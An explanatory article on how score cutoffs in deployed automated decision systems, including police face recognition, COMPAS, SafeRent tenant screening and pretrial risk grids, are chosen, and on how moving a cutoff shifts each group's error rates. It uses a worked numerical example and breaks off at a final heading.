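# How decision cutoffs are chosen in deployed automated systems, and what the choice does to fairness

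## Scores, cutoffs and the errors they produce

In 2024 British police chiefs raised the score a face match needed before a national search tool would report it, because a review had found more wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. They reversed the change the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. (Wilding and Boffey, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*)

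Many automated systems make decisions in two steps. A model first gives each person or case a score, such as the estimated probability that a borrower will default or a measure of how alike two faces are. A separate rule then flags every case whose score is at or above a cutoff. Being flagged may mean being refused a loan, called in for a scan or held until trial. The organisation that uses the model to make decisions (the deployer) is often not the one that built it (the developer), but a deployer that cannot alter the model can often still move the cutoff. Moving the cutoff changes how many mistakes the system makes and of which kind. It also changes who is affected by the mistakes, because the spread of scores usually differs between groups of people.

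### One model, two cutoffs

*Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a section of the manual for the machine learning library scikit-learn, uses a weather example to separate prediction from decision. "What is the chance that it will rain tomorrow?" is a statistical problem, and whether to take an umbrella is a decision problem. If the forecast is 40%, the decision still depends on how much one minds getting wet.

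Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, write the usual rule as d(x) = 1 if s(x) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise, where x is what the deployer knows about a person, s(x) is the score, t is the cutoff and d(x) = 1 means a flag. The score need not come from machine learning. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, uses body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) with a cutoff of 30 for risk of diabetes. That rule makes errors as a learned model does, though an index of 30 does not mean a 30% chance of diabetes.

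Changing the cutoff t changes the decisions but not the scores. The scikit-learn manual illustrates this with a model for an insurance company. By default, the library flags a case when its estimated probability is above 0.5. Tuning the cutoff to the company's own measure of value lowers it to about 0.02. Each customer's probability is the same under both cutoffs, but the number of people flagged is very different. It seems right to call these two decision systems, since customers experience only what the company does with the probability. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) makes this point for people who check systems for bias: the cutoff "defines the deployed classifier", and so determines both its accuracy and the result of its fairness audit.

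An audit's findings at one cutoff may therefore not hold at another. When ProPublica reporters examined COMPAS, an American tool that rates defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending, they treated scores above 4 as high risk. Some critics argued that only scores above 7 should count. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calculated error rates at both cutoffs and found a large gap between black and white defendants at each.

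### Counting the errors

In an invented example, two groups, A and B, have 1,000 people each, and a model gives each person one of five scores. The outcome can be anything the deployer wants to predict, such as needing care or missing a court date.

| Score | People in A | A: with the outcome | People in B | B: with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 60 | 300 | 90 |
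| 0.5 | 300 | 150 | 150 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 250 | 175 | 100 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 150 | 135 | 50 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 530 | 1,000 | 320 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the system flags 300 + 250 + 150 = 700 people in group A. Of these, 150 + 175 + 135 = 460 have the outcome and are true positives. The other 240 do not have it and are false positives. ("Positive" means only that the system flagged the person.) Of the 300 people below the cutoff, 70 have the outcome and are false negatives, and the other 230 do not have it and are true negatives. In group B, the system flags 300 people, of whom 190 are true positives and 110 are false positives. The people below the cutoff include 130 false negatives and 570 true negatives.

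Every rate in this field divides one of those counts by some total.

| Rate | Fraction | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | people with the outcome ÷ everyone | 530/1,000 = 53% | 320/1,000 = 32% |
| Selection rate | people flagged ÷ everyone | 700/1,000 = 70% | 300/1,000 = 30% |
| False positive rate | false positives ÷ people without the outcome | 240/470 = 51.1% | 110/680 = 16.2% |
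| False negative rate | false negatives ÷ people with the outcome | 70/530 = 13.2% | 130/320 = 40.6% |
| Recall | true positives ÷ people with the outcome | 460/530 = 86.8% | 190/320 = 59.4% |
| Precision | true positives ÷ people flagged | 460/700 = 65.7% | 190/300 = 63.3% |

Recall is one minus the false negative rate, so the two carry the same information. Precision differs because it has a different denominator. Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani point out in *Bias and Fairness*, a textbook chapter for people who build models for public policy, that the false positive and false negative rates divide by the number of people who truly lack or have the outcome, whereas precision divides by the number the system flagged. The same 350 false positives, 240 in group A and 110 in group B, can therefore support two correct but opposite comparisons. They are 51.1% of the people without the outcome in A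 and 16.2% in B, so A's rate is about three times B's. As a share of the people flagged, they are 34.3% in A and 36.7% in B, so B fares slightly worse.

A smaller source of confusion is whether a cutoff includes scores equal to it. In the example, 450 people, 300 of them in group A, have a score of exactly 0.5. A rule of "at or above 0.5" flags all of them, but the scikit-learn default flags only scores above 0.5 and would flag none of them. Anyone comparing two reports on the same tool has to check which convention each used if the score takes only a few values, such as a rating from 1 to 10.

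The example also includes everyone's true outcome, which deployers often lack. Rodolfa and colleagues give the case of bail, where courts learn what released defendants went on to do but not what detained defendants would have done. Recorded outcomes may also be inaccurate, since a new arrest is not the same as a new crime, and police watch some groups more closely than others. The decision can also change the outcome. *Classification* mentions a student whom a college flags as likely to drop out and then helps. If the help keeps the student enrolled, a naive count will record the programme's success as a false positive.

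### When a flag helps and when it hurts

Which group the cutoff of 0.5 treats worse depends on what a flag leads to, even when the people and their scores stay the same. If the outcome is needing care and a flag brings a place on a care programme, the harmful error is the miss, and B suffers more from it. The programme misses 130 of the 320 people in B who need care, but only 70 of the 530 in A. If the outcome is committing a crime before trial and a flag means detention, the harmful error is the false alarm, and A suffers more from it. Of the 470 people in A who would have committed no crime, 240 are jailed, compared with 110 of 680 in B.

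Rodolfa and colleagues advise deployers to look first at false positives when the intervention is punitive and at false negatives when it is assistive. The same kind of tool can be used for either purpose. Chouldechova notes that American federal courts use a risk score called the PCRA to direct risk-reduction efforts after conviction, so a high score may in effect bring a benefit, while in other settings a high score brings a stricter penalty.

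Real programmes often mix help and harm. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies the early warning systems that colleges use to find students at risk of not finishing. A flagged student gets help through a meeting with an adviser. But a student who is managing well may take the flag as a judgment that she does not belong, and her meeting uses one of the adviser's few slots. The paper treats success as the positive result, so a false positive is a struggling student who never reaches an adviser's list, which most people would call a miss. Comparing false positive rates from two sources therefore requires knowing how each defines "positive".

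### Criteria of fairness

Most statistical definitions of fairness require some quantity to be equal across groups. Calibration concerns the scores alone, before any cutoff is applied. A score is calibrated for a group if about 70% of its members with a score of 0.7 have the outcome, and likewise at every other score. In the running example, the scores are exactly calibrated for both groups. Chouldechova's version is looser, requiring only that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group. A rating from 1 to 10 can meet this requirement without being a probability.

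Corbett-Davies and Goel explain why calibration is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. A bank that wanted to turn away minority applicants could score everybody by neighbourhood and ignore income and credit history. If people in each neighbourhood default at similar rates regardless of group, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still refuse creditworthy people because of where they live.

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, meaning that the same share of each group must be flagged. At a cutoff of 0.5, the rates in the example are far apart, at 70% and 30%. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that the criterion lets a deployer pick carefully in one group and carelessly in another, as long as the percentages match, and that it rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. In the example, a perfect model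 would flag 530 people in A and 320 in B and would fail the criterion.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds, which requires both groups to have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. A model that makes no errors meets this requirement because all of those rates are zero. The example fails on both, with false positive rates of 51.1% and 16.2% and false negative rates of 13.2% and 40.6%. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal recall. In lending, the use Hardt and colleagues had in mind, this means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in either group.

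A deployer could move the cutoff without affecting equalized odds if the scores themselves satisfied it, meaning that people with the same true outcome had the same distribution of scores in every group. Hardt and colleagues show that every cutoff on such scores also satisfies equalized odds. The scores in the example are far from meeting this condition. Among people who have the outcome, 25.5% of those in A score 0.9, compared with 14.1% of those in B. In general, calibrated scores do not meet the condition when base rates differ.

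Chouldechova gives an identity that shows why. With p for the base rate,

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall.

For group A this is 1.13 × 0.52 × 0.87, or 51.1%; for group B it is 0.47 × 0.58 × 0.59, or 16.2%. The middle terms are close because precision is nearly the same in the two groups. The first term is more than twice as large for A because a larger share of A has the outcome. If precision were exactly equal, which Chouldechova calls predictive parity, false positive rates and recall could not both be equal unless the model were perfect. So the gap in error rates does not prove that the model is badly built. The identity has no bearing on whether the gap is acceptable.

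### What "post-hoc" covers

In the technical literature, "post-hoc" means after training. scikit-learn's *Post-hoc tuning the cut-off point of decision function* uses the word for choosing a cutoff for a model that already exists, as does *Operationalizing Fairness* (Singh, Kalita and Singh, 2026). The related term "post-processing" is a little wider and covers any change to a trained model's decisions that leaves the model itself unchanged. Neither term implies an afterthought. Even the first cutoff a deployer sets is post-hoc, and keeping the software's default of 0.5 counts as setting one.

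A cutoff can be changed at any point after a system is deployed. The police chiefs' reversal changed a tool already in use, and a local override lets one office change a setting that others share. For live face recognition, where cameras scan passers-by, the UK's National Physical Laboratory recommended a cutoff of 0.64 and the Home Office adopted it, but police can go lower without asking a judge, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology, reports that some police systems use 0.6. Two forces with the same product may therefore make different decisions from the same score.

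When police replace their face search software, they need a new cutoff, because companies score matches on different scales. The laboratory tested the algorithm behind the current police search tool at a cutoff of 0.8 and its intended replacement at cutoffs between 3052 and 3981, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. The old cutoff of 0.8 has no meaning on the new scale. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the second test commits to basing the recommended settings on the test evidence, and leaves later changes to policing "as a matter of operational policy".

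Some developers try to address fairness during training, but changing the cutoff later can undo their work. *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification* (2020) warns that models trained to treat groups equally do so only "delicately", at the default cutoff, and may stop doing so if it changes. The training method in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* requires the cutoff to be set before training, because its fairness term depends on it.

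The cutoff can also depend on money. Singh and colleagues mention a hospital that suddenly has fewer beds and must adjust how many patients it admits to a programme. It can do this by raising the cutoff and keeping the same model. In the running example, a cutoff of 0.5 flags 1,000 people across the two groups. If funding for a care programme falls to 600 places, the programme can no longer serve everyone flagged at that cutoff, even though the model and the people have not changed.

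## Who sets the cutoff, and why fairness is often left out

Several parties usually set or adjust a cutoff before it is used to make decisions. The developer picks one to test the model. A vendor that sells the model as a product often supplies a default. The deployer keeps or replaces that default, and a local office or a single official may depart from the deployer's setting. These parties know different things and have different reasons for wanting more or fewer flags.

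### The developer's test setting

A developer needs a cutoff to turn scores into decisions before recall and precision can be calculated. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) describes common ways of choosing one from predictive performance alone. For example, a developer can set a minimum recall and take the highest cutoff that achieves it. Cutoffs chosen this way stay the same when the deployer's circumstances change.

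In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), for example, the researchers set the cutoff for each medical finding at the 20th percentile of scores among validation images that truly showed it, so that about 80% of true cases would be flagged. They fixed that cutoff before testing and used it for every group and hospital. According to the paper's full title, race and gender differences "arise at the shared decision threshold".

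The running example has the same problem. A developer who wanted an overall recall of at least 75% would choose a cutoff of 0.5, which meets the target by catching 650 of the 850 people with the outcome, or 76.5%. That overall figure does not show that recall is 86.8% in group A and 59.4% in group B.

Other developers use 0.5. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026), on models that label the values expressed in sentences, compares four ways of setting the cutoff. One is to use 0.5, as the task's official evaluator does. Another picks, for each value, the cutoff at which the model labels as many validation sentences as human annotators did, so that false labels and missed labels cancel out in the total. This suits someone counting how often a value appears in a body of text. It would be hard to justify in decisions about people, because wrongly accepting one person does not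 make up for wrongly refusing another.

Developers know their test data well but may know little about the eventual use, and their professional incentives do not make up for this. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) analyses work from conferences on machine learning (ICML), fairness (FAccT) and health (CHIL). It finds a consistent preference for measures that suit a fixed cutoff or a fixed number of top-ranked cases, although in common real uses the cutoff is uncertain when the developer chooses the model.

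### The vendor's default

The best-known dispute over a default cutoff concerns Amazon's Rekognition, a cloud service that compares faces. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, leaving the cutoff at the default of 80%. The service wrongly matched 28 of the politicians, who were disproportionately people of colour and included six members of the Congressional Black Caucus, according to the ACLU's *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*.

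In its first statement, which appears in Inverse's *Amazon Responds to ACLU's Highly Critical Report of Its Rekognition Software*, Amazon blamed the cutoff the ACLU had used. It then explained in a blog post that 80% was good for a broad set of general uses but wrong for public safety, where it recommended 99%. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018) reproduces part of the post.

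The ACLU answered that in June 2017 Amazon and the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, had published instructions that used a cutoff of 85%, "not 95% and certainly not 99%", to find people in arrest photographs. In a separate reply, the ACLU pointed out that Amazon's website also showed 80% for verifying users by their faces.

Amazon was right that a higher cutoff would have produced fewer false matches, and the ACLU's count does not show how the errors would have been distributed at 99%. But the ACLU had tested the default cutoff, which customers get unless they change it. Recommending a higher cutoff in a blog post does not change the default, and a police force that has not read the post will not know it is using the wrong setting. A vendor in this position knows only in general how its customers use the product, and it has a commercial reason to ship something that returns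 results immediately. Amazon later restricted who could use the face-comparison service rather than the cutoff, announcing a one-year moratorium on police use in June 2020 and extending it until further notice in May 2021.

### The deployer's configuration

SafeRent, an American company that screens tenants, gives rental applicants a score between 200 and 800, and landlords accept those who reach the minimum. Mary Louis, a Black woman whose housing voucher paid about 69% of her rent, sued in 2022 after Metropolitan, a Massachusetts property manager, turned her down because of her score.

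According to the *Amended Complaint* (2022), SafeRent kept its formula secret and customers could not alter it, but landlords chose the minimum score "in consultation with SafeRent". A landlord might accept applicants who scored 500 or more and reject everyone else, or might also accept those who scored 450 to 499 with conditions, commonly a larger deposit. Landlords could also set different minimums for different occupancy levels, so the same applicant might pass when a building was half empty and fail when it was full.

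Both sides agreed that landlords set the minimum score. The parties' *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) refers to recommendations that follow "the threshold that the housing provider set". But they disagreed about what this meant for responsibility. SafeRent (2022), asking the court to dismiss the case, said that housing providers were responsible for housing decisions. The plaintiffs argued that landlords who did not know how SafeRent calculated the scores could only rely on its guidance when picking a minimum.

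In July 2023, Judge Kelley let the housing discrimination claims go ahead (*Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, 2023). At that stage a court assumes the alleged facts are true, and on those facts SafeRent's sole control of the scores gave it effective control of the decisions. The US Department of Justice had also argued that the company could be liable (Fortune, 2024).

The case settled before a trial could test the allegations. SafeRent denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, and the *SafeRent Final Approval Order* (2024) approved the settlement that November. For five years, SafeRent may not include a score or an accept-or-decline recommendation in reports from its "affordable" model. Customers who use its other models get a score only if they certify that the applicant has no voucher. The company may bring back a score for voucher holders if the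 National Fair Housing Alliance, or another agreed organisation, finds it valid for them. The terms do not limit the minimum score that a landlord may set for everybody else.

*CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), a related case in the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, concerned a criminal-record filter that the same company sold under its former name, CoreLogic. The filter used no score, but customers configured it in much the same way, choosing which offences counted and how far back to look. The court held that the company had not caused a Connecticut applicant's rejection, because the landlord had chosen the settings and made the decision. This ruling followed a full trial, whereas the court in Kelley had only allegations to consider. The ruling still gives vendors a reason to prefer customers who choose their own settings.

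### Local choice and local override

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many American courts use after an arrest, is designed to let each jurisdiction set its own cutoffs. It gives a person two scores from 1 to 6, one for the likelihood of missing court and one for the likelihood of new criminal activity. Each jurisdiction then draws up a grid, the release conditions matrix, that converts each pair of scores into a level of supervision, and the lines between levels are the cutoffs.

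The *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the initiative that supports the tool, tells a local team to set the level in every box of the matrix. The team should usually include judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and victim services staff. The matrix covers only people a judge has already decided to release, so detention is not one of its levels.

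Local teams set very different cutoffs. In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, a person who scores 4 on both scales is at risk level 4 of 5. In the *Sample Release Matrix* from California's Calaveras County, the same scores put a person at level 1 of 3, the lowest, even though the matrix lists that person as 73% likely to appear in court and 68% likely to stay free of arrest. The comparison is rough because the levels need not carry the same conditions in both places.

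A judge can then depart from the grid. APPR's *Promoting Success* describes the levels as guidelines and leaves the final decision to judicial officers. By contrast, when Louis tried to appeal to Metropolitan with references from a landlord and an employer, its staff replied that they did not accept appeals and could not override the screening.

### Why fairness drops out

Surveys of practitioners usually ask about fairness as a whole. Ferrara, Sellitto and colleagues surveyed 117 professionals and concluded that AI developers still treat fairness as "a second-class quality aspect". *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and de Souza Santos, 2025) reports interviews with 26 practitioners from 23 countries about fairness requirements, but not specifically about cutoffs. Evidence on why fairness is left out when someone sets a cutoff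 therefore has to come mostly from particular systems.

One reason is that 0.5 looks neutral. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* uses 0.5 and states that this requires the scores to be probabilities and a false positive to be as bad as a false negative. If flagged people are jailed, this treats holding one harmless person as exactly as bad as releasing one who goes on to commit a crime, a ratio few people would choose.

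Medicine has more experience of considering the costs of errors when setting cutoffs. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) notes that panels writing clinical guidelines generally recommend cutoffs other than one half. Their advice on colorectal cancer screening implies a higher cutoff for people aged 76 to 85 than for those aged 50 to 75. The paper also quotes a 2018 study of bail by Kleinberg and colleagues, who complained that machine learning applications "typically focus solely on the Data → Prediction link". A developer who considers the work finished at the prediction has no reason to ask about the costs of errors. Singh and colleagues call the choice of cutoff "rarely neutral" for safety, efficiency or equity. The same is true when a vendor chooses the default.

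Fairness tests may also miss the cutoff that people actually face. Papers at FAccT, a conference about fairness, also tend to use measures at a fixed cutoff. The audits New York City requires for hiring tools can compare scores with the sample's median instead of the employer's cutoff. Tests can cover a range of cutoffs. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* retrained its model at each of nine cutoffs, from 0.1 to 0.9, and audited every version at its own cutoff. A deployer that only moves the cutoff doesn't need to retrain the model, but it does need to know each person's group and what happened to them.

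Deployers often lack that information. McConvey and colleagues studied college early warning systems using 168,550 student records, but could not compare students by whether they were the first in their family to attend college, because only 47% had a recorded answer. The records grouped together everyone whose gender was missing or neither male nor female, and these 154 people were too few for reliable error rates. The researchers also lacked records of which students had received help, so they could not separate its effects from the students' original risk. Contracting with a vendor makes matters worse by dividing the information between two organisations. The vendor knows which features the model uses and what it optimises, while the college knows its students and how many advisers it has.

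Data on outcomes can be harder to get than data on groups. *DACTYL* (2025), a study of detectors for AI-written text, sets cutoffs for student essays on its own test collection because neither educators nor developers are likely to have labelled essays from real classrooms. A school that buys a detector therefore has no good way to learn how many honest students it will accuse, let alone whether it will accuse honest students from some groups more often.

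Courts that adopt the PSA have a temporary version of this problem. In the places where researchers developed the tool, people with the lowest score on both scales succeeded about 90% of the time, but a new jurisdiction does not know its own rate until it has used the tool and analysed the results, which can take years. In 2023, Policy Research began a study of 4,570 cases in Pennington County, South Dakota, dating back to June 2018, that included a comparison of the tool's performance across demographic groups.

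Deployers also tend to treat the cutoff as a setting rather than a policy that someone should approve. In an email that the plaintiffs quoted, one property that used SafeRent said its role was to pass the information on and "wait for a passing score". Its staff did not know why applicants failed and saw no need to find out. In the Connecticut case, the landlord, WinnResidential, had configured the filter itself but denied knowing "the exact details as to the denial of each applicant" because it had "trust" in the vendor's reports.

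The PSA's cutoffs can be set through a proper process that includes defence lawyers. But the four principles that APPR gives teams for filling in the grid concern the least restrictive conditions and the likelihood of success, and none involves comparing groups. APPR does mention demographic groups in its guide's discussion of money bail, which it suggests dropping partly because release rates for some groups would probably rise.

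Incentives probably matter more than any of these gaps in knowledge. The deployer sees the benefits of its cutoff, while other people bear most of the errors. A landlord notices when a tenant stops paying, but if it wrongly rejects a reliable applicant and another takes the flat, it loses nothing and never finds out. According to the complaint, SafeRent's marketing promised management renters who would help it "maximize net operating income". British police forces complained about lost leads, which they could count, and got the national search cutoff lowered again. The people more likely to be wrongly matched had no part in that discussion.

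Pretrial supervision has the same imbalance, though it is less obvious. Officials will hear about a released person who commits a crime, but probably not about one who loses her job because of unnecessary check-ins. APPR cites two studies in which monitoring people at low risk of failure had no effect or made failure more common, so excessive caution can harm the public too.

### The case for leaving the choice to deployers

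A vendor that fixed one cutoff for every customer, instead of leaving the choice to deployers, would still be making a value judgment, and would know less about the harm errors do in each setting. With Rekognition, for example, a cutoff strict enough for police searches might keep locking employees out of a face login system, while one loose enough for the login would be dangerous in a police search. *Threshy* (2020) is a tool that helps software engineers set cutoffs for prepackaged machine learning services. The engineers work with subject experts because the right cutoff differs between applications.

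Local differences can also be legitimate. A county with no pretrial monitoring staff cannot sensibly adopt a grid that assigns half its defendants to monitoring, and APPR advises teams to revise their grids as resources grow or shrink. Local officials can answer to residents for the result, unlike a vendor in another state.

This argument is strong for consequences that the deployer bears or can observe, such as staff time, missed cases and unpaid rent. It is much weaker for consequences that fall on applicants and defendants. A landlord or a police force may know no more about those than the vendor does, and has less reason to ask. The case for local choice is therefore strongest when a body like the PSA's policy team sets the cutoff. That team includes people whose job is to speak for those affected, while a leasing office choosing a minimum score has nobody in that role.

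A vendor could also limit the range of settings and let customers choose within it. The plaintiff in the Connecticut case argued for something similar, saying that CoreLogic could have left older records, and charges that had not led to convictions, out of its filter. The court rejected the argument, reasoning that federal law lets the company report such records and that making them available to a landlord does not itself violate the Fair Housing Act.

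## How moving one cutoff changes each group's error rates

When a cutoff is raised, the system flags fewer people, so it raises fewer false alarms but misses more of the people who have the outcome. This happens in every group, but by different amounts. The table below shows the running example at four cutoffs, with the same people and scores.

| Cutoff | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | Gap in points | Ratio, A to B | False negative rate, A | False negative rate, B | Gap in points | Ratio, B to A |
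|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80.9% | 47.1% | 33.8 | 1.7 | 1.9% | 12.5% | 10.6 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 51.1% | 16.2% | 34.9 | 3.2 | 13.2% | 40.6% | 27.4 | 3.1 |
| 0.7 | 19.1% | 5.1% | 14.0 | 3.7 | 41.5% | 64.1% | 22.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.2% | 0.7% | 2.5 | 4.3 | 74.5% | 85.9% | 11.4 | 1.2 |

At all four cutoffs, group A has more false alarms and group B has more misses. Group A is therefore worse off if a flag means detention, and group B is worse off if it means a place on a care programme.

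Raising a cutoff can shrink the gap between two groups' false positive rates while increasing the ratio between them. If a court that detains flagged people raises its cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9, the gap between groups A and B falls from 34.9 points to 2.5, but the ratio rises from 3.2 to 4.3. An official could truthfully report that the disparity has almost gone, and a critic that it has grown. Among 1,000 harmless people from each group, the old cutoff jailed 349 more from A than from B, and the new one jails 25 more. The ratio reflects how the remaining errors are divided between the groups. A accounted for 240 of the 350 people wrongly jailed at 0.5, and 15 of the 20 at 0.9. The gap seems the better guide to how much harm a change removes, but it cannot show whether the remaining harm falls more evenly.

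The false negative ratio moves in the opposite direction, falling from 6.6 to 1.2, so a single change of cutoff can make one ratio worse and the other better.

### Why the ratio grows as the gap shrinks

This happens because of the tails of the score distributions. In a simple example, two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, one centred half a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above the other. With a cutoff one standard deviation above the lower group's average, 15.9% of the lower group and 30.9% of the higher group score above it. At two standard deviations, the figures are 2.3% and 6.7%, and at three they are 0.13% and 0.62%. The gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to half a point, while the ratio grows from 1.9 to 4.6.

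A bell curve falls off proportionally faster further from its centre. The lower group's centre is further from the cutoff, so each increase in the cutoff removes a larger share of that group's members who were still above it. Raising the cutoff from two to three standard deviations above the lower group's centre removes 94% of them, compared with 91% in the higher group.

James Scanlan, a Washington lawyer, has argued since 1987 that people who measure inequality overlook how making an outcome less common tends to raise the ratio between groups' rates of it. *Race and Mortality Revisited* (Scanlan, 2014) gives the example of a test that 20% of an advantaged group and 37% of a disadvantaged group fail. Lowering the pass mark until 5% of the advantaged group fails would bring the other group's failure rate to about 13%. The gap would fall from 17 points to 8, but the ratio of failure rates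 would rise from 1.85 to 2.60. Incomes follow the same pattern. In the United States in 2004, 31.0% of black people and 14.9% of white people had incomes below 125% of the poverty line, a ratio of 2.08. Below 75% of the line, the ratio was 2.48. Scanlan criticizes federal regulators for urging lenders and schools to shrink large racial ratios in adverse lending outcomes and student discipline by reducing those outcomes, which tends to raise the ratios.

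This pattern does not always hold. *Risk ratios and Scanlan's HRX* (2017) proves that for bell curves it holds at every cutoff only if the two standard deviations are equal. Even standard deviations of 1 and 1.1 make it fail at some cutoffs. More generally, the pattern is guaranteed if one group becomes steadily more common relative to the other as scores rise. The running example meets this condition. Among people without the outcome, the share of A at each score divided by the share of B rises steadily from 0.4 at a score of 0.1 to 4.3 at 0.9. *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, which compares maternal and child health across countries, concludes that both the ratio and the gap depend on how common an outcome is. It also found places that kept relative inequality low while death rates fell. A deployer that raises its cutoff should therefore expect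 the ratio to rise, but cannot assume that the tails explain the whole increase.

### Why the rates cannot all match

In Chouldechova's identity, the false positive rate is the product of p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate; (1 − precision)/precision; and recall. The middle term is the number of false positives per true positive, which is one for every nine at a precision of 90%.

At a cutoff of 0.9, both groups in the example have the same precision, 90%. The formula gives false positive rates of 3.2% for A (1.13 × 0.11 × 0.25) and 0.7% for B (0.47 × 0.11 × 0.14). The middle term is the same for both, so the difference comes from the base-rate term, which is 2.4 times as large for A, and recall, which is 1.8 times as large. For the false positive rates to match at equal precision, B's recall would have to be 2.4 times A's, which would leave the false negative rates far apart. Precision and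 both error rates can all be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the system never flags anyone wrongly.

Chouldechova used this result to explain the dispute over COMPAS. Her data covered 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants in Broward County, Florida. Within two years, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. She plotted the error rates for every cutoff on the ten-point scale. Precision was about equal across race at cutoffs of 4 or higher, as the tool's maker, Northpointe, had argued in its defence. False positive and false negative rates were unequal across the range, as ProPublica had charged. Both claims were accurate, and with those reoffending rates, equal precision made unequal error rates unavoidable.

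A calibrated score does not guarantee equal precision either. In the example, precision at a cutoff of 0.3 is 57.8% for A and 46.7% for B, because precision averages over everyone above the cutoff and a larger share of A's flagged people have high scores.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result about the scores themselves. It uses three conditions: the score must be calibrated in each group, the average score among people who have the outcome must be the same in both groups, and so must the average among people who do not. The last two conditions resemble equal false negative and false positive rates, but they apply before anyone picks a cutoff.

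The running example shows why the conditions collide. When a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people with the outcome. In A they add up to 530, of which people with the outcome hold 338 (an average of 0.64) and people without it hold 192 (an average of 0.41). In B the averages are 0.49 and 0.24. Now suppose that both groups had the same two averages, x for people with the outcome and y for people without it. In each group p would equal p·x + (1 − p)·y, which rearranges to

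y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x).

Since p/(1 − p) is 1.13 in A and 0.47 in B, one pair of averages can satisfy both equations only if x is 1 and y is 0. That is perfect prediction, where everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. Without perfect prediction, the two groups can have the same averages only if their base rates are equal.

Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to a human judge's estimates as well as a model's, because it makes no assumption about how the scores are produced. A score that meets all three conditions can still be useless. When two groups have the same base rate, for example, giving everyone that rate as a score meets the conditions exactly but does not distinguish one person from another.

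### Three causes of a gap

A gap in error rates can come from different base rates, from a score that separates one group less well, or from miscalibration. Telling these apart requires measuring how well the score ranks people within each group. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

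The next table keeps the people in the example and the cutoff of 0.5, and changes only the scores in B.

| Scores in B | AUC, A and B | Calibrated in B? | False positive rate, A and B | False negative rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original example | 0.77 and 0.79 | Yes | 51.1% and 16.2% | 13.2% and 40.6% |
| Everyone scored 0.32, B's base rate | 0.77 and 0.50 | Yes | 51.1% and 0% | 13.2% and 100% |
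| Everyone scored one step too high | 0.77 and 0.79 | No | 51.1% and 47.1% | 13.2% and 12.5% |

In the original example, the score ranks people about equally well in both groups and means the same thing in each. The gap in error rates comes from the groups' base rates and the spread of risk that goes with them. Corbett-Davies and Goel found a similar pattern in a model of violent reoffending they built from the Broward County data. Police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. The model's AUC was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, yet its false positive rate was much higher for black defendants.

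When the score cannot separate people in B at all, the direction of the gap depends on whether the group's average is above or below the cutoff. A cutoff of 0.5 flags nobody in B, and a cutoff of 0.3 would flag everybody. So a worse score can make an error rate look better. Corbett-Davies and Goel showed this by deliberately making the scores of black defendants less accurate, merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the average. With the cutoff at 25%, the false positive rate for black defendants fell as the scores got worse and matched the white rate when the AUC had dropped to 0.57, but the people still above the cutoff were no longer the riskiest.

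The miscalibrated version comes closest to equalized odds by treating people with the same risk differently. It flags someone in B who scores 0.5 and has a 30% chance of the outcome, but not someone in A who has the same chance and scores 0.3. In effect, B faces a lower risk cutoff. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that COMPAS was miscalibrated by sex. Fewer than half of the women who scored 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men, and women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5. Any single cutoff on that scale therefore flags women at a lower risk than men. Wisconsin addresses this by using separate risk tools for women and men.

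A deployer can correct miscalibration without building a new model, but fixing poor separation requires better data or a better model. If the groups' base rates really differ, neither repair will remove the gap in error rates.

### People far from the cutoff

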